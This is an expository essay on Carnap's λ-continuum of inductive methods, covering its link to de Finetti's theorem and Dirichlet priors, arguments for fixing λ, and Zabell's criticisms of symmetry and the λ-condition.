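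Suppose, for instance, that the chance is either 0.2 or 0.8 and that both are equally probable. The probability that the first ball is black is 0.5. The probability that the first two are black is the average of 0.04 and 0.64, which is 0.34. So once we have seen one black ball, the probability of another is 0.34/0.5, or 0.68. As with Van Horn's hypotheses about the share of black balls, the first ball matters only because it is evidence about the chance. In general, if p is the unknown chance, a particular sequence of n balls with h black ones has the probability

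the average of p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h),

where the average runs over all values of p, each weighted by how probable it is beforehand. De Finetti proved that every symmetrical function over an endless sequence has this form, and that only one set of weights fits each function. The weights are a prior over the chance.

This holds only if the sequence is endless. The contrary function treats its two balls alike but gives "both red" a probability of only 0.1. If the chance of red averages 0.5, its square averages at least 0.25, so no prior yields the contrary function.

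For Carnap's family with two kinds, the prior is a Beta distribution, which gives each chance p a weight proportional to p^(λ/2 − 1) × (1 − p)^(λ/2 − 1). At λ = 2 both exponents are zero, so every chance between 0 and 1 has equal weight. The confirmation function is then c*, which for two kinds is Laplace's rule. The prior is concentrated near 0 and 1 when λ is below 2, and around 1/2 when λ is above 2.

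| λ | Probability that the chance is below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Probability that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.47 |

Someone who uses λ = 10 is almost certain, before seeing any balls, that black is neither very rare nor very common, so nine black balls out of ten raise their probability that the next ball is black only to 0.70. Someone who uses λ = 1 thinks such a lopsided result quite likely from the start and raises that probability to 0.86.

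With more than two kinds, the unknown quantity is a list of k chances that add up to 1, and the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the Beta to such lists. The correspondence holds in both directions. As *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains, the λ-condition fixes all the moments of the prior, and these determine it completely. For two kinds, the moments are the probabilities of drawing one black ball, two in a row, three in a row and so on. Under c* these are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and only the flat prior gives these numbers. Zabell reports that Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker showed in 1979 that, for two kinds, only Beta priors make the probability of the next ball rise linearly with the count. The extra assumption for k = 2 is therefore an assumption about the shape of the prior.

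None of these priors was new in 1952. Laplace had used the flat prior for k chances in 1778, and it gives the formula for c* directly. Many 19th-century writers criticised the idea that a flat prior expresses complete ignorance. Amid this criticism, the actuary G. F. Hardy in 1889 and the mathematician W. A. Whitworth in 1897 proposed the Beta family to express existing knowledge.

De Finetti's theorem makes it hard to regard λ as a purely logical constant, because choosing λ amounts to saying how probable it is, before any evidence, that one kind will greatly outnumber the others. *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, a book chapter on Carnap and his predecessors, presents this as one possible guide to choosing λ, with small values for people who expect the kinds to be unequal in number and large values for people who expect a balance. It concludes that so vague an argument leaves much to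 be desired in an a priori theory of rational induction. This seems fair, because we rely on what we know about dice and ravens when we expect a balance among the faces of a die but not among the colours of ravens.

Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, contrasts Carnap's early view that rationality requires symmetry with de Finetti's view that symmetry is a personal judgement about the situation, which itself takes some knowledge. Nobody is obliged to make this judgement, but a person who makes it and then learns by a rule that conflicts with it is inconsistent. On de Finetti's view, the theorems in this field are conditional. If you judge both the order and the counts of other kinds irrelevant, then you must use some value of λ.

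In 1952 Carnap took a practical view of the remaining choice. He thought of an inductive method as an instrument, which a person may change "just as he changes a saw or an automobile" if it proves unsatisfactory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later preferred a more principled choice, made in the light of a theoretical framework, and regarded a choice based on particular experiences as inferior.

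### Unequal starting values

The 1952 system still gives every kind the starting value 1/k, so the problem of the book cover remains. Suppose λ is 2 and the only ball seen so far was red. In a language with the kinds "red", "green" and "blue", the probability that the next ball is red is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 5/9. In a language with only "red" and "not red", it is (1 + 1)/3, or 2/3.

In his "Basic System of Inductive Logic", which appeared in two parts in 1971 and 1980, after his death, Carnap replaced 1/k with a separate starting value γ_i for each kind. The γ values are all positive and add up to 1, and the formula becomes

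c = (s_i + λγ_i) / (s + λ).

If red has γ = 1/3, the probability that the next ball is red is now 5/9 in both languages, because "not red" has γ = 2/3, the sum of the values for green and blue. In an example from Maher, the first kind has γ = 1/4, λ is 2, and three individuals are of the first, second and third kinds. The probability that a fourth is of the first kind is then (1 + 2/4)/(3 + 2), or 3/10. The proof hardly changes. It still needs more than two kinds or an assumption of linearity, but it no longer requires that the kinds be treated alike. In de Finetti's terms, the prior can now be any Dirichlet distribution, including asymmetric ones.

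Carnap proposed to derive the γ values from an attribute space, rather than leave them to taste. An attribute space is a geometrical arrangement of all the most specific properties of one type, such as all the exact shades of colour. The γ of "red" is the share of the space that red occupies. Maher illustrates this with a cube whose three axes measure the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. If the region we call "red" takes up a twentieth of the cube, then red has γ = 1/20. If three of the first ten things observed are red and λ = 2, the probability that the next is red is 3.1/12, or about 0.26. With γ = 1/2, it would be 0.33.

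One can draw a colour space in several ways, however, and red will occupy different shares of them. Maher grants this but thinks that any natural representation will agree well enough with our vague sense of how probable red is, and that if one does not, we should choose another. But then that vague sense decides which geometry to use, so the attribute space can make the judgement precise but cannot correct it or supply an independent reason for it.

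### Similarity between kinds

Even with γ, the λ-condition rules out reasoning from the similarity between kinds. Suppose the kinds are red, orange and blue, each with γ = 1/3, and λ is 2. The probability that the next thing is red falls from 1/3 to 2/9 whether the first thing we see is orange or blue. Most people would expect an orange thing to be better evidence for a red one than a blue thing is. Carnap knew this, and considered the λ-condition appropriate only where such differences in similarity are insignificant.

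For the other cases he introduced a further parameter, η (eta), which measures how similar two properties are. He took it, like the γ of each property, from the geometry of the attribute space, where orange lies closer to red than blue does. Observing one property can then count in favour of similar ones. The next table shows how the number of open parameters had grown before he introduced η.

| System | Value for the next individual of kind i | Numbers left open with k kinds |
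|---|---|---|
| c* (1950) | (s_i + 1)/(s + k) | none |
| Continuum (1952) | (s_i + λ/k)/(s + λ) | 1: λ |
| Basic System, without similarity | (s_i + λγ_i)/(s + λ) | k: λ and k − 1 of the γ values |

Ten colours require ten numbers. They also require 45 values of η, one for each pair of colours, unless an agreed geometry supplies those values.

Carnap left his treatment of similarity unfinished, and others have tried to complete it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed mixing several of Carnap's functions instead of adding a parameter. Suppose we have equal confidence in two functions, both with λ = 2. The "warm" function gives red, orange and blue initial probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the "cold" one gives them 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Red then has probability 0.30. Observing an orange thing raises our confidence in the warm function, and observing a blue thing lowers it. The probability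 of red falls to 2/9 after orange but to 1/6 after blue, so the colour more similar to red lowers its probability less.

Huttegger shows that because the mixture still satisfies symmetry, the influence of similarity fades as observations accumulate. A lasting influence requires giving up symmetry as well as the λ-condition, as several later systems do. Huttegger regards these systems as somewhat ad hoc because it is unclear what assumptions about the observations they rest on. For most of them, nobody had found axioms that entail the rule in the way that regularity, symmetry and the λ-condition entail Carnap's formula.

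## Attempts to fix the value of λ

Regularity, symmetry and the λ-condition allow every positive value of λ, so choosing a single confirmation function requires a further reason to prefer one value. Carnap and others have looked for such a reason in the accuracy of the estimates, in experience, in intuition and in the idea of an unknown chance.

### The most accurate value

Carnap judged a value of λ by how close its estimates come to the truth. As he pointed out in 1952, nobody can say for certain how well a method does in the actual world until all the observations are in. Even estimating how well it will probably do requires an inductive method, which is what we are trying to choose. So he assumed a complete description of a world and calculated how well each value of λ would perform in it. French (2015) sets out the calculation in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*.

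Suppose that an urn contains a very large number of balls of k kinds, and let r_i be the true share of kind i. Someone draws s balls and estimates each share by Carnap's formula, (s_i + λ/k)/(s + λ). The estimate can go wrong in two ways. The observed frequency varies by luck from one sample to the next, with variance r_i(1 − r_i)/s. The formula also pulls every estimate towards 1/k, which is a mistake unless r_i happens to equal 1/k. Averaged over all samples of size s, the squared error for kind i is

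[s r_i(1 − r_i) + λ²(1/k − r_i)²] / (s + λ)².

Adding up over the kinds gives

(sA + λ²B) / (s + λ)², where A = 1 − Σr² and B = Σr² − 1/k.

Here Σr² is the sum of the squares of the true shares. It is 1 if all the balls are of one kind and 1/k if all kinds are equally common. As λ increases, the slope of the error has the same sign as λB − A, so the error falls until λ reaches A/B and rises from then on. The most accurate value is therefore

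λ = (1 − Σr²) / (Σr² − 1/k).

The best λ depends on the true shares but not on the sample size. If 0.9 of the balls are black and 0.1 are not, the squares of the shares add up to 0.82, and the best λ is 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.42/0.08, or 5.25. With equal shares, the denominator is 0 and the best λ is infinite, because the starting value of 1/2 is exactly right and using the sample only adds noise. The next table gives the average squared error in the estimated share of black after ten draws.

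| λ | True share 0.9 | True share 0.7 | True share 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0210 | 0.0250 |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0177 | 0.0207 |
| 2 | 0.0107 | 0.0157 | 0.0174 |
| 10 | 0.0423 | 0.0153 | 0.0063 |
| infinite | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0 |

In the first urn, λ = 10 produces almost five times the error of λ = 1, while in the last, λ = 1 produces more than three times the error of λ = 10. The best value depends on the shares, which the person drawing the balls is trying to find out. Carnap had already remarked in 1950 that, of any two inductive methods, each does better than the other in some state-descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the "no-free-lunch" theorems of machine learning, which suggest that every reasonable method has presuppositions and fails where they are false.

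Many statisticians preferred λ = 0, the rule of following the observed frequency, because it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true share over all samples. Carnap did draw one firm conclusion from the calculation, that this rule is less accurate than some specifiable alternative in every world that contains at least two unlike individuals. Suppose that nine of ten balls drawn from an urn of a thousand are black. The most uniform urn consistent with this has 999 black balls, and the best λ for it is about 0.004. The best λ for the actual urn cannot be lower. Average error falls steadily as λ rises from 0 to the best value, so λ = 0.004 is certain to have a smaller average error than λ = 0. Surprisingly, this follows by deduction alone, but it rules out only λ = 0. For an urn of a million balls, the same argument would give a λ of about 0.000004.

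Someone who does not know the shares might instead choose the λ that makes the largest possible average error as small as possible. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed this minimax approach for decisions in general. For two kinds of ball it gives λ = √s, the square root of the sample size, which makes the average error the same whatever the true share. After ten draws, λ is about 3.2 and the average error is 0.0144. After a hundred draws, λ is 10. In an appendix to his 1952 book, Carnap treated a rule with λ = √s as a member of his family. According to French, the statistician Leonard Savage soon wrote to Carnap that a λ that changes with the sample size violates Carnap's own conditions. For example, if black starts at 1/2 and λ = √s, the probability of drawing black, black, white is 0.078 and that of black, white, black is 0.0625, but symmetry requires the two to be equal because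 they differ only in order.

Averaging the error over all possible shares does not fix λ either, because we must first decide how probable each share is. If all shares are equally probable and there are two kinds, r(1 − r) averages 1/6 and (1/2 − r)² averages 1/12, so the best λ is 2. If we instead weight the shares by the Beta distribution that corresponds to another λ, such as 10, that λ is best.

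### Learning λ from experience

Carnap compared changing an inductive method to changing a saw or a car. He said a person might consider how often the method's predictions had come true, how large its errors had been, how simple its calculations were, and even how elegant its rules were. Anyone who felt that the method gave observations too little weight could move to a smaller λ. Carnap was thinking of a single method that a person applies to all inductive problems until they replace it, not one λ for dice and another for ravens.

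John Lenz, a former student of Carnap's, objected to this in *Carnap on Defining "Degree of Confirmation"* (1956). Suppose 80 of the 100 balls drawn from an urn were black, and our function gives a probability of 0.75 that the next one will be black. We then find many urns with the same record, and the next ball is black in only half of them. These draws don't refute the statement that the degree of confirmation was 0.75, because that statement is analytic, but we would still want a different function. If we switch to the function that would have done best so far, we are assuming that it will keep doing well, which is an inductive conclusion. To defend that conclusion we need a confirmation function, either the one in question or another that needs the same defence.

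Carnap wrote a ten-page reply in the autumn of 1956, which French describes from the archives. He argued that a person who settles on 0.75 is only expressing a willingness to bet at three to one, not predicting anything. This choice also fixes λ at 20, since (80 + 10)/(100 + 20) = 0.75. Choosing λ is then the same sort of decision, but it sets a betting policy for all cases. Carnap thought it reasonable to keep a function because it had done well in the past, and he saw no need for a further principle about the future.

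The philosopher of science Carl Hempel replied to Carnap that this missed Lenz's point. If we justify choosing a saw by the special steel it is made of, we rely on a general empirical statement about how hard that steel is. Hempel seems right. Carnap was entitled to say that adopting a policy asserts nothing, but a good record is a reason to keep the policy only if past performance bears on future performance, and the choice of λ decides how strongly it does.

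We can make learning λ explicit by treating it as unknown and giving it a prior. Suppose we think λ = 1 and λ = 10 equally probable and then draw ten balls, nine of them black. That sample is about 2.4 times as probable on λ = 1 as on λ = 10, so the probability of λ = 1 rises to 0.71, and the probability that the next ball is black is 0.82. Someone who began with a probability of 0.9 for λ = 10 would arrive at 0.73 from the same sample, only because their prior over λ was different. We could treat that prior as unknown too and learn about it from further data, but this would require a prior over priors, and so on. Learning about λ in this way also takes us outside Carnap's continuum, because a mixture of two values of λ violates the λ-condition when there are more than two kinds.

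In practice, the regress does less harm when there is plenty of evidence from similar cases. Someone who has emptied a thousand similar urns knows how much their contents vary, and almost any prior over λ will then lead to nearly the same value. But that value is for urns of that type, and dice would need a different one. It also depends on a great deal of evidence, whereas Carnap wanted a function for people to start from. *A Natural Law of Succession*, a 1995 paper on estimating probabilities from counts, similarly argues that having to choose such a parameter in advance usually defeats the purpose of inductive inference.

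### Subjective factors and inductive intuition

In 1957 Carnap expanded his reply to Lenz into a manuscript called "How can induction be justified?" He divided the problem into two tasks: justifying the axioms, and justifying the choice of one method from all those that satisfy them. He doubted that rational reasons could fully justify that choice and wrote that "certain subjective factors must influence the choice". He meant stable features of a person's temperament, which one might measure as a degree of caution or "inductive inertia". Hempel found the manuscript too sketchy, and Carnap never published it.

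Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that a person whose degrees of belief violate the probability axioms will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the 1950s Carnap's colleagues John Kemeny and Abner Shimony applied this argument to confirmation functions. They also considered a stricter requirement, that nobody should accept bets on which they could lose but could not win. The stricter requirement implies regularity. These results support the axioms but do not fix λ, because every positive value meets both requirements. Shimony complained that there was no "intuitive and a priori method for choosing a small range" of values for λ.

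Carnap finally appealed to what he called inductive intuition, the capacity to recognise that one inductive judgement is more reasonable than another. He compared someone without it to a blind man, and held that nobody could prove an inductive axiom to such a person. In the part of his Basic System that appeared in 1980, he tested different values of λ on various examples. According to Maher, Carnap concluded that λ should not be much less than 1 or much greater than 2. Since whole numbers are simplest, he proposed either 1 or 2.

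His examples can be imitated with colours. Suppose that red has an initial probability of 1/2 and that the first thing we see is red. With λ = 0.1, the probability that the next thing is red is 0.95, which most people would think far too high after one observation. It is 0.75 with λ = 1, 0.67 with λ = 2 and 0.6 with λ = 4, all of which seem acceptable. If the initial probability of red is instead 1/20, seeing one red thing raises the probability of another to 0.53 with λ = 1 and to 0.37 with λ = 2. Someone offered an even bet on red should then accept it if λ is 1 and refuse it if λ is 2, but few people would claim to see intuitively which value is right.

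Intuition also gives different answers for different subjects. After one six, λ = 2 raises the probability of a second six from 1/6 to 0.44, and nobody would bet on a die that way. Carnap could reply that our extensive knowledge of dice belongs in the evidence, and that λ is for someone without that knowledge. This is fair, but it weakens the appeal to intuition, because nobody has ever been in that position, and the intuitions Carnap consulted belong to people who have long known about dice, coins and colours.

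### Maher's argument for λ = 2

Maher accepts Carnap's range of values for λ but thinks we can narrow it to one. By de Finetti's theorem, we can treat a property such as red as having an unknown physical chance. If the initial probability of red is 1/2, the expected value of this chance must also be 1/2. Maher finds it natural to make the prior over the chance uniform, so that all values between 0 and 1 are equally probable. In Carnap's family, this prior corresponds to λ = 2.

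The mathematics is correct, so the argument depends on the uniform prior, and Maher says little in its favour beyond calling it natural. But a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. Instead of the chance p, we could use the angle whose squared sine is p. A good reason to use this scale is that a large sample lets us estimate the angle about equally precisely whatever its value. A uniform prior over the angle gives λ = 1. A uniform prior over the logarithm of the odds corresponds to λ = 0, although its probabilities cannot add up to 1. *A Natural Law of Succession* reports that the most widely advocated value is half an imaginary observation for each kind, which also gives λ = 1 for two kinds, and gives λ = 5 for ten.

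Maher's argument also requires a property with an initial probability of 1/2. Suppose there are four kinds, each with an initial probability of 1/4. The property "of the first or second kind" then has an initial probability of 1/2, and a uniform prior over its chance gives λ = 2. But a uniform prior over all combinations of the four chances gives λ = 4, as in c*. No prior can be uniform in both ways. If the first three things are all of the first kind, the probability that the next one is too is 0.7 with λ = 2 and 0.57 with λ = 4. Maher could prefer λ = 2 because it does not change with the number of kinds, which is a real advantage but has nothing to do with treating all chances alike.

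For properties whose initial probability is far from 1/2, λ = 2 has some odd consequences. If the initial probability of red is 1/20, the corresponding prior gives a probability of about 0.69 that the chance of red is below one in a hundred. Someone who thinks that red covers a twentieth of the range of colours need not believe that its chance is probably so low.

### The charge of arbitrariness

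Alan Hájek charged that λ is arbitrary. Maher first replied that the function would still be logical in Carnap's sense, which supports only claim (a), that the values follow from the definition. Maher reports that all four philosophers who commented on his paper objected that Hájek does not mean by "logical" what Carnap meant. He answered that Hájek had criticised a claim of Carnap's, and that what Carnap claimed depends on what Carnap meant. This is a sound defence of Carnap's words, but it does not address claim (b), that rationality picks out one function for a given language.

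Maher also replies that the choice is not arbitrary. Its purpose is to make the function a good explication of the ordinary concept of inductive probability, and he thinks λ = 2 serves that purpose best. This answers the charge that there is no reason for the choice, but a choice can have good reasons without being the only reasonable one. A country that sets its voting age at 18 has reasons to avoid 5 and 50, but those reasons do not show that a country that chooses 17 is making a mistake. Claim (b) requires the stronger conclusion that someone who uses another value of λ, such as 1, is making a mistake.

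Maher cannot easily say this, because he grants that the ordinary concept is vague. Ordinary judgement rules out λ = 0.1 because of what that value implies after one observation, but it does not clearly favour either 1 or 2, and simplicity and fruitfulness may not settle the choice either. Maher's defence therefore shows that using λ = 2 is reasonable, which is less than claim (b) requires.

### λ as a fact about a person

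Another approach infers λ from a person's choices. Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, considers a doctor choosing treatments for patients, each of whom has exactly one of at least three diseases. Wakker's conditions concern only the doctor's preferences between treatments, given the diseases of earlier patients. The preferences must fit expected utility, with utilities that do not change as evidence comes in. Each new case of a disease must make a bet on that disease more attractive, and the order of earlier cases must not matter. A bet on the first disease must also be worth the same after a case of the second as after a case of the third. This last condition is the λ-condition stated in terms of bets, and Wakker notes that it fails when two of the diseases have a common cause.

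He proves that a doctor who meets these conditions updates by Carnap's formula, and that the doctor's preferences determine λ uniquely. For example, suppose the doctor starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of three diseases. After seeing one case of the first disease, he will pay up to 50 for a ticket that pays 100 if the next patient has it. If the sums are small enough that utility is proportional to money, his probability that the next patient has it is 1/2, so (1 + λ/3)/(1 + λ) = 1/2 and λ is 3. A colleague who would pay up to 60 has a λ of 1.5.

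Prices are a misleading guide to a person's probabilities when the stakes are large. Someone may pay at most 300,000 for a ticket that pays a million if an event happens, and the same for one that pays a million if it does not. Treated as probabilities, these prices add up to 0.6 instead of 1, but the person may just dislike risk. Wakker therefore measures utility first, by finding out which improvements the person regards as equally large, and then derives the probabilities.

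The theorem gives λ a definite meaning, but it does not determine which of the two doctors is right, since both satisfy all the conditions. Wakker treats λ as the size of a hypothetical sample, which should be large when the doctor's prior information is reliable and small when the earlier patients closely resemble the new one. These guidelines are sensible, but applying them requires medical knowledge.

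### Subjectivism or explication

Carnap's views on choosing a method changed several times, and on a common and well-supported interpretation he drifted from an objective concept of probability to a subjective one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by accepting ever more functions as adequate he moved closer to the Bayesian position that all probability functions are adequate, which his student Richard Jeffrey then adopted. In "The Aim of Inductive Logic" (1962), Carnap described the function that governs how a person forms beliefs from evidence as a trait of the person's "underlying permanent intellectual character". He also imagined designing a robot that reasons perfectly and forgets nothing, and asked what rules we should give it. Savage wrote to him that he would build the robot "with my own present credence", that is, with his own degrees of belief.

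Carnap always rejected this interpretation. In *Probability and confirmation in logical empiricism*, Sznajder (2021) reports that he insisted in 1963 that nothing he had ever said made his concept of probability subjectivistic. She adds that early critics wrongly took him to have endorsed a single rational function, which would make the later systems look like more of a retreat than they were. In her conference paper *What Is Probability*, she reconstructs inductive logic as a project of explication and asks whether the real problem is that we are unclear about labels such as "subjective". French similarly compares Carnap to an engineer who looks for a design that is good enough and keeps improving it. On this account, c*, the continuum and the Basic System are successive designs for the same purpose, and a new design need not mean a new view of what probability1 is.

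Carnap's denial is convincing on claim (a). In all his systems, the definition of the function determines the value of c(h, e), whoever uses it. He also continued to require that the function a person starts with be symmetric, though he allowed that the person's beliefs at a given moment may reasonably violate symmetry. His position on claim (b) did change. In 1950 he hoped to narrow the class of functions to one. By 1957 he doubted that rational reasons could complete the selection, and in his last work he chose λ = 1 or 2 over the values in between because whole numbers are simpler.

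## Zabell on the assumptions behind the continuum

Everyone who looked for the right value of λ took Carnap's family for granted. The family follows from regularity, symmetry and the λ-condition, so anyone who can reasonably reject one of these assumptions need not use any value of λ. Sandy Zabell, the American mathematician who completed Johnson's proof, asked in several papers what we commit ourselves to by assuming symmetry and the λ-condition.

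### Symmetry and the order of events

Here are two invented records of twenty days' weather, in which W is a wet day and D a dry one.

- Settled: WWWWW DDDDD WWWWW DDDDD
- Changeable: WDDWW DWWDD DWDWW DWWDD

Each record has ten wet days and ten dry ones and ends on a dry day. The weather changed three times in the settled record and eleven times in the changeable one. Most people would expect another dry day after the settled record and would have little idea what to expect after the changeable one.

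A symmetrical function must give rain tomorrow the same probability after both records. That probability is the weight of the record with a wet day added, divided by the weight of the record itself. The two records are rearrangements of each other, and they still are when we add a wet day to each, so symmetry gives them equal weights before and after the addition. With λ = 2, the probability of rain after either record is 11/22, or 1/2. Changing λ or mixing several values of it can't make the two probabilities differ, because the resulting functions are still symmetrical.

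A rule can take account of order by applying Laplace's rule only to the days that followed a dry day. Each record has nine such days. In the settled record, one of the nine was wet, so the probability of rain after a dry day is (1 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 0.18. In the changeable record, five were wet, so the probability is 6/11, or 0.55. This rule satisfies Markov exchangeability, a weaker requirement under which two records are equally probable if they start with the same weather and contain the same number of transitions of each type, such as dry to dry or dry to wet.

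De Finetti studied weaker symmetries of this sort because he regarded symmetry as a personal judgement about a case. In Huttegger's example of a medical trial, a doctor may think that order makes no difference among the men or among the women, but refuse to treat a man's result as interchangeable with a woman's.

In *The Rule of Succession*, Zabell (1989) reaches the same view through history. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century writers often compared observing nature to drawing balls from an urn, and critics such as John Venn gave cases where the comparison failed. In Zabell's view, exchangeability finally made the comparison precise. Observations are like draws from an urn to the extent that somebody judges them exchangeable. A forecaster who thinks that wet days come in spells can decline to make that judgement without breaking a rule of reasoning.

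Carnap replied that symmetry constrains only the function a person starts from, their initial credibility. Knowledge of weather fronts counts as evidence, and once e includes it, c(h, e) need not treat all days alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he regarded a confirmation function as part of the framework that makes it possible to test statements. Laplace had expressed a similar reservation about his own rule. He calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day, given five thousand years of sunrises, but added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

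This reply works when the reason for treating days differently comes from other knowledge. In the two records, however, the order of the days is itself the evidence. Someone who starts with a symmetrical function for "wet" and "dry" will never learn from such records that weather comes in spells, however long the records are.

Carnap could answer that we should state the order by adding the relation "is the day after" to the language. Swapping the names of two days then changes the statements about their order as well as those about rain, so symmetry no longer makes the two records equally probable. Symmetry is then very hard to deny, since it requires only that names make no difference. But the formulas of the continuum cover only properties of single individuals, so they give no value for such a language. We get the continuum only if we leave the order out, and whether we may do so depends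 on the case.

Zabell also doubts that anyone can describe the state of having no evidence. The logician William Stanley Jevons had argued that, for someone who does not know what "platythliptic" means, the statement "a platythliptic coefficient is positive" has probability 1/2. Keynes objected that we do know something about the words "coefficient" and "positive", and asked whether every sentence in Arabic has probability 1/2 for someone who knows no Arabic. Zabell concludes that anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about it. By this reasoning, someone who understands "wet day" well enough to adopt it as one of Carnap's basic properties probably also knows that one day follows another.

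### What the other kinds can tell us

The λ-condition has the strange result that seeing an orange thing lowers the probability of red as much as seeing a blue one does. In Skyrms's example, if a wheel of fortune has stopped several times close to 40 and never at 41, the λ-condition makes 41 as probable as it would be if the wheel had stopped close to 90. Some later systems let similarities between kinds count permanently, but then the probabilities may never approach the observed frequencies. Huttegger accepts this where the kinds influence one another.

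The numbers on a wheel have a known arrangement, so a defender of the λ-condition can treat them as a special case. Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992) raises an objection that applies even when we cannot tell the kinds apart beforehand. Suppose we know that a die favours one face and that the other five are equally probable, but we don't know which face it favours. We throw it a hundred times and get one of these results.

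| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Second result | 20 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

On the first result, we would guess that the die is biased towards face 1 and put the probability of that face at about 0.20. On the second, the die is clearly biased towards face 2. The other five faces, including face 1, came up 60 times between them, so we would put the probability of face 1 at about 0.12. But because face 1 came up 20 times in both results, the λ-condition requires it to have the same probability in both. Under c*, that probability is 21/106, or about 0.20.

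A defender could point out that we knew something about this die. Zabell answers that ignorance about the kinds requires only that swapping them make no difference, just as swapping individuals makes none. The throws 6, 4, 6, 4, 4, 5, 1, 2, 5 should then be as probable as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, because in each sequence one face came up three times, two came up twice and two came up once. This requirement allows the number of faces that came up once, twice and so on to affect the next prediction. Alan Turing seems to have been the first to see, while breaking codes during the Second World War, that these numbers are informative. The λ-condition does not let them affect the prediction, so it is an additional assumption about the kinds. Zabell understands its appeal, because no finite list of parameters describes all the functions that meet the weaker requirement.

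The number of kinds seen so far should matter too. Suppose there are ten possible species of bird on an island and we have seen ten birds. Under c*, the probability that the next bird belongs to any given unseen species is 1/20. If all ten were crows, nine species are unseen, and the probability that the next bird is of a new species is 0.45. If the ten belonged to eight species, it is only 0.10. Most people would draw nearly the opposite conclusion, since ten crows in a row suggest that the other species are rare or absent.

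### Species that nobody foresaw

The island example assumed that we knew the ten possible species. Carnap's formula needs a list of kinds before the first observation, but naturalists often do not have one. Zabell imagines someone who arrives in new terrain expecting to see crows and comes across a giant panda. Statisticians call this the sampling-of-species problem. The observer had not thought of the panda at all, which is different from having given it probability zero.

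The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases in 1838 but did not justify it. Zabell explains it with an urn that contains coloured balls, one colour for each known species, and one black ball. We draw a ball at random. If it is coloured, we put it back with another of the same colour. If it is black, we put it back with a ball of a new colour. The black ball's weight relative to the others is a parameter, θ (theta). If we start with only the black ball, then after N draws the probability that the next draw is a particular species seen n times is n/(N + θ), and the probability that it is a new species is θ/(N + θ).

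Suppose that a naturalist has seen six crows, three gulls and one panda.

| Next animal | θ = 1 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Gull | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Panda | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| New species | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The naturalist could not have assigned a probability to pandas before knowing that they existed, but could have had an opinion about patterns, such as whether the third animal would be of the same species as the first. With θ = 1, the probability that the first three animals are all of one species is 1/3, and the probability that they are all of different species is 1/6. Exactly two of them can match in three ways, each also with probability 1/6. The probability of a pattern therefore does not depend on the order of the animals. Symmetry takes this form when the species have no names in advance. The English mathematician John Kingman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem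 for such patterns in the 1970s.

The rule is also a limiting case of Carnap's continuum. If λ stays fixed and the number of species k grows without limit, the starting value 1/k approaches zero. The formula (s_i + λ/k)/(s + λ) then becomes s_i/(s + λ) for a species already seen, and the unseen species together receive the remaining λ/(s + λ). So θ is the same parameter as λ. The function c* has no such extension, because it sets λ equal to k, so the probability of each species falls to zero as k grows.

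Zabell concludes that De Morgan's rule is far from arbitrary, since it arises from what he calls the canonical "ignorance prior" for patterns of this kind. This is a good argument for the form of the rule but not for De Morgan's choice of θ = 1, and the table shows how much depends on θ.

The rule also has a milder form of the fault c* had on the island. It gives a new species the same probability after ten crows as after ten birds of ten different species. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* describes a later extension, the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process. With its second parameter, σ (sigma), the probability of a new species is (θ + σK)/(N + θ), where K is the number of species seen so far. If θ = 1 and σ = 1/2, this is 0.14 after ten crows and 0.45 after ten birds of eight species. The more sensible prediction again requires one more parameter.

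Carnap recognized that the problem was important. Zabell learned from Richard Jeffrey that Carnap had considered replacing the list of kinds with the relation "belongs to the same species as", but set the idea aside because he thought the subject was too undeveloped for such complications.

### Why no law gains any probability

The zero that c* gives to a law about an infinite universe comes from multiplying many probabilities that are each a little below 1. Let λ = 2 and let there be two kinds, positive and negative. After s positive instances and no negative ones, the probability that the next is positive is (s + 1)/(s + 2). If it is, the probability for the one after that is (s + 2)/(s + 3), and so on. The probability that the next n are all positive is the product

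(s + 1)/(s + 2) × (s + 2)/(s + 3) × … × (s + n)/(s + n + 1) = (s + 1)/(s + n + 1),

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. For any fixed s, this tends to 0 as n grows. After ten positive instances, the probability that the next eleven are all positive is only 1/2. After a hundred, the probability for the next thousand is 0.09, and De Morgan called this result "at variance with all our notions". On the same formula, five thousand years of sunrises give a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next four thousand years.

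Other values of λ have the same problem. After s positive instances and no exceptions, the probability that the next instance is an exception is λ(1 − γ)/(s + λ), where γ is the initial probability of a positive instance. This shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/s. The sum of 1/s over all s grows without limit, so the probability that no exception ever occurs is zero for every positive λ.

Zabell thinks the result is unsurprising given the prior. If every possible number of positive instances among N is equally probable, "all positive" has a probability of 1/(N + 1), so when N is large the law is very improbable before any observation. He sees two possible responses. The first is to accept the result and deny that finite experience could ever make an unlimited law probable, as De Morgan did in 1838. Carnap's remark that an engineer bets only on his own bridge is close to this. Zabell calls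 this response "stonewalling" and prefers the second, which is to change the prior. In his view, a prior of zero for the law is not neutral, because it amounts to being certain that the law is false.

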